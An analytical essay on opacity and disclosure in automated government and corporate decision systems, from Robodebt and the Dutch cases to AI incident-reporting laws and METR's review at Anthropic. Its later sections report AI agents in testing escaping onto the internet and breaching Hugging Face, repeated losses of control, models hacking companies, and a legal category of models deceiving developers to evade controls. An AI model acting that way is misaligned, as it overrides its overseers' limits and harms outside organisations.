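Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half, and truthfully reports no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000, so the software assigns her A$500 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to owe 13 × A$200 = A$2,600, although she owes nothing and every figure entered into the calculation was correct. The department also added a 10% recovery fee.

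The department gave recipients an income figure and left them to disprove it. Previously, according to Kyrou (2024) in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, an officer reviewed the most suspicious files and often asked the employer for information. The new scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips that were several years old.

By the end of 2016, the averaging was public knowledge, and critics were calling it inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The public didn't know that government lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Ministers meanwhile claimed that the department had not changed how it calculated debts. The government also used the media to hit back at critics and singled out recipients who complained, according to Royal Commission findings that the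 prime minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The department had paused the scheme that January and then resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in a second department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. The commission cleared four other people of corruption. It did not refer either official for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal trial. The Ombudsman had legal powers and asked the right question, but the favourable conclusion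 probably helped the scheme run for another two and a half years.

Recipients could also challenge their debts before a tribunal, which heard first appeals in private and did not publish its decisions. Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the averaging method in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, so roughly four in five went against it. The department did not appeal, and it went on averaging other people's incomes. An appeal would usually have led to a published decision. Kyrou reports that in May 2018 someone in the department recommended against appealing because it would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge who later wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing.

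The department could also keep a court from ruling on income averaging by dropping individual debts. In 2019 it dropped a debt of A$40,000 after Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne woman, challenged it in the Federal Court, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). The scheme raised A$1.76 billion in debts, so dropping hers cost the department little. Legal aid lawyers brought further action. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that parts of the averaging process broke the law, and the government then stopped raising debts from averaged income alone.

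The Royal Commission estimated that about 526,000 people were affected, while *Accountability and justice*, an earlier call for the inquiry, put the number at about 433,000. The news agency AAP reported that more than A$750 million was wrongly collected from 381,000 people. The inquiry also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving demands.

The Australian government had expected Robodebt to save A$4.7 billion. It saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind back, a net loss of A$565 million. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement that will share A$475 million among about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That total probably includes refunds,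 which cost the budget money but only return what people never owed.

Secrecy therefore left the government as a whole worse off. It protected ministers who had promised savings and officials who would have had to admit a mistake, while a later government paid most of the compensation. Even Cabinet was not properly informed, because the proposal it approved in 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In the insurer's calculation, the owner has a single set of interests. That simplification fails here because the people who chose secrecy did not pay the compensation.

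The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also said departments should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and officials should justify secrecy for each Cabinet document instead of relying on the label "Cabinet document", which works much like a company's trade-secret label.

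A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. It must publish a decision if its president thinks the legal conclusion or policy implications are significant, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou, a judge, thinks these rules would have led the tribunal to confront the scheme by March 2017. This seems plausible, although a department could still give up its weakest cases before a ruling.

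### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, began scoring claims from 0 to 1 for the risk of error or fraud. Even the staff who handled the flagged files didn't understand the criteria, according to Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*. One criterion was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported, citing research by Amnesty International.

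Parents accused in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal couldn't find out what they had done wrong. Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband sent proof of their childcare costs in 2014, and the tax office asked for more documents without saying which ones. It then stopped the benefit and demanded €7,000, €9,000 and €5,000 for different years. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that the tax office had an incentive to recover as much as possible, whether or not an accusation was true, because it had to prove that the system was efficient.

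Lawyers, members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered the affair over several years. In 2019, after years of applying the rules strictly, the country's highest administrative court began to consider whether repayment demands were proportionate. The government fell about a year and a half later (Verfassungsblog, 2021). A full explanation of the risk score would have helped parents challenge their selection but would not have softened the repayment rules, so the software was only part of the cause. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) blamed all branches of government but concluded that the legal safeguards eventually worked.

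By the end of 2025, the Dutch state had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on the repair, or roughly €158,000 per victim, according to government answers to parliament published as the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). It has budgeted €11.3 billion in total. The main compensation payments account for only about a quarter of spending so far.

Part of the difficulty is that officials now have to reconstruct what happened to each family. A quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised victims. A family's file can run to more than a thousand pages, and officials took an average of 91 days to redact and deliver one in 2025, falling to 45 days in early 2026. Courts have ordered the recovery office 17,937 times to decide by a deadline, and it has missed 14,083 of those deadlines.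 The state is now paying much more to reconstruct the reasons for the tax authority's decisions than the authority saved by not explaining them at the time.

### SyRI

Another Dutch system, SyRI, compared records from several agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and property. The software gave points for each warning sign, and more points for less likely signs. It flagged anyone whose score passed a threshold, and an agency could then investigate them.

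The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them. The government announced each project in its official gazette, and people could ask whether they were in the register of flagged people, but they would have had to suspect it first. The ministry could keep their names there for two years. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) notes that the government introduced SyRI despite major objections from the data-protection authority and the Council of State.

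Civil society groups, two individuals and a trade union federation sued the Dutch State over SyRI. The State told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree, not a self-learning system, but it refused to disclose the model, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it therefore could not check the State's description or tell whether the system discriminated. Discrimination was a concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

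The judges accepted the State's estimates, which included €153 million in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud, and agreed that the government had good reason to fight it. But they struck down the law because it did too little to protect people's privacy. It did not reveal how the risk model worked and had no other safeguards to make up for that secrecy. The ruling leaves room for a secret model that an independent body examines before each use, much like the option of showing an insurer's gameable rules only to its regulator.

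The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued. The lawsuit ended the system, but nobody ever made the model public. The number of people harmed and the cost are unknown. The court knew of only five projects since the law took effect, and most people flagged in them may never have found out that they had been flagged.

SyRI is the clearest case here of an owner facing consequences for withholding information about its system. Unlike most customers or job applicants, the judges knew what the State was withholding and had the power to act on it.

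### Michigan and Arkansas

Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When an employer's records conflicted with a claimant's, the software sent the claimant questions. If she didn't reply in time or gave the wrong answer, it could decide that she had committed fraud without any employee reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest. People who later sued the software's suppliers said that MiDAS sometimes spread a person's income evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did.

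Many claimants never saw the questions, because the agency had posted them to online accounts that people stopped checking once their benefits ended. The notices gave little detail about what the claimants had supposedly done. Lawyers and a trade union sued in 2015, reporters took up the story, and the agency eventually reviewed its decisions. Of 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone, 93% were wrong. The review later expanded, and the known number of people falsely accused rose to about 40,000. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, on top of the money it had already refunded.

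In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled and older people could receive through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement, but now they asked a long list of questions and the software sorted each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32. Nurses couldn't explain such cuts because they didn't know how the software worked.

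Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and obtained the algorithm's details in court. The lawyers and the algorithm's designer discovered that the state's software left out some information about diabetes and handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The errors affected hundreds of people, mostly by cutting their hours of care. A state judge stopped the programme in 2018 because the state had not properly consulted the public before adopting it. The financial cost was far smaller than Robodebt's, but losing 24 hours of care a week can mean having nobody to help with eating or using the toilet.

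Of these cases, Arkansas most strongly supports disclosing the code itself. A plain description of the rules would not have revealed the mistakes, because the software did not follow the rules the state thought it had adopted.

### Rotterdam and Denmark

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of European cities about the software they used to score welfare recipients. Only Rotterdam gave them the model, its source code and the data used to train it. After months of negotiation, they could run the model, and they found that it scored parents, women, young people, people with roommates and people with substance abuse problems as riskier. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021.

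Rotterdam was the most open of the cities and received the most detailed criticism, while the cities that refused to share information avoided it. An official elsewhere could reasonably conclude that refusing was safer.

Amnesty International examined Denmark's benefit-fraud algorithms in 2024 and reported that 90% of the cases opened because of one of them did not involve fraud, according to Fortune (2024). This figure isn't comparable to Michigan's 93%, because Michigan's software decided that people were guilty, while the Danish cases are investigations. If, hypothetically, 2% of claimants commit fraud, a system that is right 10% of the time finds fraud five times as often as random checks would. Whether this justifies the intrusion on the other 90% depends on how unpleasant the investigations are and who is investigated. Outsiders can't judge that from a single percentage, so Amnesty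 asked for audits and more transparency.

### Did disclosure help cheats?

The Dutch State said that publishing SyRI's model would help people evade it. This was probably true for some warning signs. In 2005 an earlier Dutch project compared welfare recipients' water use with the living arrangements they had declared. A man who claimed to live alone in a flat but lived with his partner could defeat that check at little cost by leaving a tap running in the flat, without changing where he lived.

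Most of what came out in the other cases was much harder to exploit:

| System | What became public | Could people exploit it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The averaging method | Hardly, since the income figures came from tax records | Critics, lawyers and tribunal members challenged the method |
| Arkansas | The rules for sorting people, and errors in the code | Perhaps, by exaggerating needs to the nurse | Lawyers found that the software had cut people's care by mistake |
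| Rotterdam | The model, its code and its training data | Not by changing age or sex, but perhaps by lying about roommates | Journalists found which groups received high scores |
| SyRI | A few examples of warning signs | Some of them | The court ended the system while the model was still secret |

None of these records describes a wave of cheating after disclosure, but they are weak evidence that disclosure doesn't lead to cheating. Rotterdam had already retired its model, SyRI's was never released, and disclosure in Robodebt gave people little to exploit. The cases do show that agencies often stay silent for reasons unrelated to gaming. In May 2018, the department running Robodebt worried that an appeal could undermine the whole scheme. It had no fraud-detection method to protect, since averaging was already public.

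The case for secrecy also depends on how much fraud there is. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commission's evidence was that fraud in Australia's welfare system was tiny. If so, a little more fraud would probably have cost much less than the A$565 million that the scheme lost. An agency could reply that secret checks keep fraud low, but it would have to show that, and Robodebt's method wasn't secret. The Dutch sums were larger, so the argument for hiding particular warning signs was stronger there, but it didn't justify hiding how often the system was wrong.

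Agencies could test more directly whether secrecy prevents fraud. An agency that runs the same fraud screen in twenty towns could publish the screen's rules in ten of them, chosen at random, and send investigators to check a random sample of claims in all twenty. If fraud rose only in the ten towns with published rules, the agency would have evidence for secrecy and an estimate of how much fraud disclosure added.

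### The systems that leave no record

An opaque system that pays the right people on time rarely leads to a lawsuit or a royal commission, so these cases can't show how often opacity causes harm. Suppose agencies run 1,000 opaque systems and 50 of them are seriously faulty. If inquiries examine ten of the faulty systems and one of the others, a reader who generalized from their reports would conclude that ten in eleven opaque systems do serious harm, when the true figure is one in twenty.

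The same example has 40 faulty systems that nobody has discovered. Opacity helps keep them hidden, so counting known scandals could also understate the problem. There is no good comparison group of open systems either, because if people can see a fault, they may complain early and the agency may fix it, which leaves little for an inquiry to report.

The selection problem matters less for claims about a single case. The recommendation against an appeal in 2018 is direct evidence that officials preferred to keep a legal question out of public view. That holds however many well-run systems there are, but the recommendation doesn't show how common such advice is.

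Scandals can also make people suspicious of systems that may be working well. In November 2026 the Australian tax office was sending letters to employers about unpaid pension contributions, and media reports compared the letters to Robodebt. *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026) reports that the treasurer confirmed a pause, while the tax office said that it had collected A$2.2 billion in such liabilities. The total shows that many employers did owe money, but not how many of the letters were wrong. Without an error rate, employers who received a letter had little basis for judging whether the comparison was fair.

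## Company and court records on testing and documentation

Private companies rarely face a royal commission, but a lawsuit can force them to hand over internal records. In the United States this happens during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other its relevant documents. The liability models predict that a company which expects a bad test result will avoid the test. Such companies are hard to find in court records, because a company that never tested has no results to hand over. The records mostly show companies that tested and then stopped, or that are disputing who may read their documents. Much of the material is also one side's allegation, which no court has yet judged.

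### Meta's deactivation study

In November 2025, unredacted filings became public in a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other social media companies. The districts allege that Meta shut down internal research after it found causal evidence that Facebook harmed users' mental health, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In the 2020 project, code-named Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to Meta documents that the districts obtained in discovery, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

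The districts say Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on negative press coverage of social media. According to TechSpot's summary of the filing, at least one researcher on the project objected internally that the survey did point to a causal link, and staff compared the company's handling of the data to the tobacco industry's. The districts also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Reuters' *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*.

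Meta doesn't deny that it stopped the study. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study was a pilot to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects. Legal Reader quotes him as saying that it could not, "and that is the reason this study did not continue". Expectation effects are a real problem here, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and nobody can offer them a placebo. If they have read that Facebook makes people unhappy, they may report feeling better regardless of how it affected them.

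Both explanations predict that Meta would stop after the pilot, so the decision to stop doesn't show which is right. It would help to know whether Meta tried a better design, and whether it also dropped pilots with the same flaw when the results made the company look good. If it had dropped eight of ten flawed pilots with unfavorable results and two of ten with favorable ones, Stone's explanation would be hard to believe.

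Whatever the motive, stopping at the pilot stage let Meta say that it had no reliable evidence of harm, which it could not have said after a full study. The case only partly fits the models, because Meta did run the pilot and its staff put their objections in writing. Those messages are now evidence against Meta, and another company's lawyers might conclude that their client should never run such a pilot.

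### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Patients and their families have sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. They allege that the companies used it to refuse care, in breach of insurance documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth says this rests on a "faulty premise" because the tool does not make coverage decisions. A judge dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims go ahead. No court has decided which side is right about the tool.

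In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided which records the patients' lawyers could have. UnitedHealth had resisted producing records from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. She ordered it to produce records back to 2017, because the lawyers could identify a change in practice only by comparing records from before and after it.

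| Records the patients asked for | Must UnitedHealth produce them? |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions | Yes |
| All documents analysing or discussing nH Predict | Yes |
| The tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines | No |
| Savings that UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital when it bought naviHealth | Yes |
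| The internal AI Review Board's papers on nH Predict, and its members' names | Yes |
| Government investigations into AI in decisions about care after hospital | Yes |
| Internal investigations into its other algorithms and AI tools | No |

Elkins refused the request for the source code on grounds of relevance, not trade secrecy, because the claim was about who made the decisions. The code and the medical guidelines would probably matter a great deal if the patients were suing over the tool's accuracy. What outsiders can learn through a lawsuit therefore depends on which legal claim survives, and that claim may have little to do with what they most need to know.

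The order could still reveal whether anyone tested nH Predict, because UnitedHealth must produce documents analysing the tool, including any accuracy test. If it produces no test, the patients' lawyers will know that too. UnitedHealth has a board that reviews its AI, which counts against the idea that the company simply avoided finding out how accurate the tool was, although such a board might never ask for an error rate.

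Elkins wrote that a 2024 Senate report confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. She cited the increase to explain why the older records were relevant, but did not find that the denials were wrong. The company adopted naviHealth's services and nH Predict together, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

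So far discovery has informed the patients' lawyers much more than the public. UnitedHealth had until 29 April 2026 to hand over tens of thousands of documents, according to *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton, 2026). On 1 September, nearly three years after the suit began, Elkins was still moving deadlines. The *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the patients until mid-October to name their experts.

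### Bias audits that lawyers commission

UnitedHealth argued that its review board's papers were irrelevant. A company that had run the same review through its lawyers might have had a stronger objection, attorney-client privilege, which in American law protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. Employment lawyers commonly recommend conducting bias audits under this privilege. The lawyer hires a statistician, who reports to the lawyer, and the employer learns the result as part of the lawyer's advice. If the audit finds bias, the employer can change the tool before commissioning another audit for publication.

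Letting employers keep audits private, like a privilege for self-testing, can encourage them to look for bad results, but it also makes published audits less informative. Suppose a borderline hiring tool has an even chance of passing an audit, depending on which months of data the auditor uses. An employer that commissions three private audits, each on different months, has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of passing at least one, and can then publish an audit of the months that passed.

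Privilege covers what the employer and its lawyer told each other, but not the underlying facts. A rejected applicant who sues can still demand the hiring records, and her own expert can calculate the selection rates. An employer that cites a favourable audit in its defence may also have to hand over unfavourable ones. Privilege therefore protects the employer best when nobody sues or when the employer has kept few records.

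A lawyer can also reasonably argue against running an audit. No federal law requires one, and an employer that found a problem and didn't fix it looks worse in court than one that never checked. California has weakened that argument by coming close to judging employers on what they should have found out. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have treated evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a discrimination claim, and have required employers to keep data from automated decision tools for four years.

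Nobody knows how many employers follow either piece of advice, because outsiders cannot tell a privileged audit from one that was never done. Few audits have been published in New York, which could mean that employers are keeping their audits privileged or not doing any.

### Duties to report incidents

Developers of the most powerful AI models have begun to face a duty to tell the government when something goes wrong. The United States has no general rule of this sort, though states have started to fill the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may not have to report it to anyone unless the behaviour also involves a data breach, harms consumers, affects investors or falls under a rule specific to the company's industry.

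| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities rules for public companies | The company determines that a cybersecurity incident matters to investors | Four business days | In force |
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |

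In July 2026, Illinois adopted a law modelled on the other two (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

California's definition of an incident is narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), three of the four kinds require actual harm:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
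- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

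The reporting duty covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its guide to these rules that the fourth kind of reportable event excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. That exclusion resembles a privilege for self-testing, because a developer can try to make its model misbehave without having to report each success to the state.

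In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the breach did not meet the reporting threshold in that law, SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. By then OpenAI's own breach was public, so a stricter rule would mainly have exposed incidents at OpenAI and its rivals that were not yet public.

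The wording of the trigger for reporting affects how much a developer gains by not looking for incidents. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Under New York's rule, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, a developer can't postpone the duty by never formally concluding that an incident took place. It must still have learned the facts, though. Neither trigger covers an incident that the developer missed because it didn't read its own records.

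Suppose two developers each run 10,000 test sessions, and in 1% of them an agent escapes its test environment. The first developer reviews every session and finds 100 escapes. The second reviews a random 500 sessions and finds about five. If the law required them to report the escapes they found, the careful developer would look about twenty times as dangerous. A regulator could correct this by also asking how many sessions each had reviewed, since both would then show a rate of about 1%.

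California's SB 53 indirectly pushes developers to look for incidents. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how it identifies and responds to incidents, and must follow it. A large developer that promised round-the-clock monitoring and did none would break the law even if it never discovered an incident. But the developer writes the framework itself, so it can promise little. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, accepts that companies hold much of the expertise, and argues that California will need to make sure they report enough about serious incidents.

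The public will see little of these reports, which go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public-records law. The office's first yearly report to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would use a broader definition, with four triggers, three of which don't require harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

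The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, argues that mandatory reports should cover clearly defined harms and that near-misses should be reported voluntarily. Its members would benefit from that arrangement, and developers have little private reason to share such information voluntarily. The argument still has some merit, because a duty to report near-misses can discourage developers from looking for them, just as a duty to publish test results can discourage testing. Extending mandatory reports to near-misses would work better together with a minimum standard for monitoring.

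### What OpenAI knew

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He alleges public nuisance and breach of the state's unfair competition law, which covers misleading the public. He did not rely on SB 53's reporting duty.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing a sign would matter under a rule that punishes only actual knowledge, but the state doesn't have to choose between them because it treats both as failures of monitoring. According to the complaint,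 OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company facing a knowledge-based rule would offer that as a defence, but the state presents it as evidence of alarming gaps.

The case therefore depends only partly on what OpenAI knew. California courts generally don't require proof of intent under the unfair competition law, and the state can win that claim by showing that OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards were misleading. OpenAI's knowledge probably matters more to the nuisance claim and to how a judge would view its conduct.

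The state says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. In the statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI did not address the number. It said that it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations, and that the suit singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab."

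The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000 per defendant, far too little to change how a large AI company monitors its tests. Courts can count violations by other measures, such as the number of people misled, which could make the total much larger. An order requiring a company to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

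Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, relies more directly on what the company knew. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings. This is also an allegation, but if the suit succeeds, companies will have good reason to act on employees' warnings and some reason to discourage employees from writing them down.

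### Logs, and companies that publish bad news

There is some evidence to the contrary. Merken and Scarcella note that OpenAI published two reports on the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Neither disclosure proves that openness benefits a company. Hugging Face already knew about OpenAI's attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. Anthropic's report is somewhat better evidence, although the companies it named as victims or outside researchers might have discovered the hacks anyway.

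AI systems also make it harder to avoid keeping records. A claims clerk who refuses a request may leave one line in a file, while software can store every input, output and version change, often by default. OpenAI could hardly have told the attorney general about 80 losses of control without records of them.

Courts can stop companies from deleting logs of AI output. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September. Keeping logs can also reduce users' privacy, since the order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete and that had nothing to do with the case.

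In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller doesn't disclose. American judges can similarly tell a jury to assume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to the company that lost them. Under the federal rules, however, the judge must first find that the company had a duty to preserve the records and destroyed them to deprive the other side of them. A company will usually escape this instruction if it never created the records, or if it routinely deletes its logs after 30 days and did so before anyone threatened to sue.

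A log also records what a system did, but not whether it was right. If an insurer's tool predicts that a patient needs 14 days in a nursing home, the log will hold that prediction and the data behind it. Somebody has to follow up with the patient after day 14 to learn that she needed 20. The insurer can keep every log for ten years and still not know the tool's error rate unless somebody samples the cases and checks them.

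## What the owner sees and what outsiders are shown

If the insurer does sample and check its cases, it will be the first to know its tool's error rate, and may be the only one that ever does. Complete logs, better tests and software that can search both help an owner understand its AI-run operation, but they help outsiders only if the owner shares what it finds.

### Who uses explanation tools

Engineers have built tools that explain a model's individual decisions, usually by estimating how much each input raised or lowered the result. Such a tool could show a borrower why a lender rejected her. Umang Bhatt, Alice Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people in about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They found that most deployments of these tools were for machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, not for the people the models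 affected.

Those interviews predate the wide use of large language models, but the incentive behind the finding hasn't changed. The owner gains when an engineer discovers that a model relies on a faulty input and fixes it, but may face a complaint if a borrower discovers the problem.

Later studies suggest that outsiders also want something different from what engineers use. In *"Help Me Help the AI"* (2023), Sunnie Kim, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues studied 20 users of a bird-identification app. The users cared less about technical details than about practical information, such as how to give the app better input. The app's developer loses nothing by helping them, because both want the bird identified correctly, whereas a lender and a rejected applicant often want different things.

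Explanation tools also contradict one another. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared six explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often gave different reasons for the same prediction, and practitioners tended to choose between them by rules of thumb. An engineer can run several methods and investigate when they disagree, but a borrower sees only the one explanation the lender picks.

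### Explanations from an interested party

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues point out that people mostly demand explanations when their interests conflict with the owner's. A separate tool produces post-hoc explanations after the model has decided. The owner can choose whichever explanation suits it, and because realistic models allow many defensible explanations, nobody can show that the chosen one is wrong.

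A hypothetical lender's model takes a rating of the applicant's neighbourhood, subtracts 15 for each missed payment, and approves anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant with a neighbourhood rating of 40 and two missed payments scores 10 and is rejected. A common type of tool explains her score by comparing her with the average person in a group that the lender chooses.

| Comparison group | Average rating | Average missed payments | Effect of her neighbourhood | Effect of her missed payments |
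|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | 1.5 | −5 | −7.5 |
| Approved applicants | 70 | 1 | −30 | −15 |

Both rows describe the real model accurately. If the lender compares the applicant with all applicants, it can tell her that missed payments were the main reason. If it compares her with approved applicants, the main reason was where she lives. That explanation might lead to a discrimination claim, because a neighbourhood can stand in for race. A lender that fears such a claim will use the first row.

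A regulator could fix the comparison group in advance, but the lender would still choose the explanation method and its settings. Bordt and colleagues conclude that lawmakers can often reach their goals better by other means. Their objection has little force when an engineer debugs her own model, since she has no reason to mislead herself. It is also weaker when a regulator can run the model and produce the explanations herself. So it matters who gets access to the operation and what they may say afterwards.

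### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The best-documented recent test of these questions concerns AI research, which is becoming an AI-run operation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, according to the company's August 2026 risk report. Outsiders have reason to care how much this speeds up Anthropic's progress, because faster progress would give governments and safety researchers less time to prepare for each new generation of models.

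From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, investigate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included some fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked nor was allowed to try unreleased models itself.

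Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. On Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index, scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

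Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a long commentary on METR's report, writes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was one jump in 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Even specialists had underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

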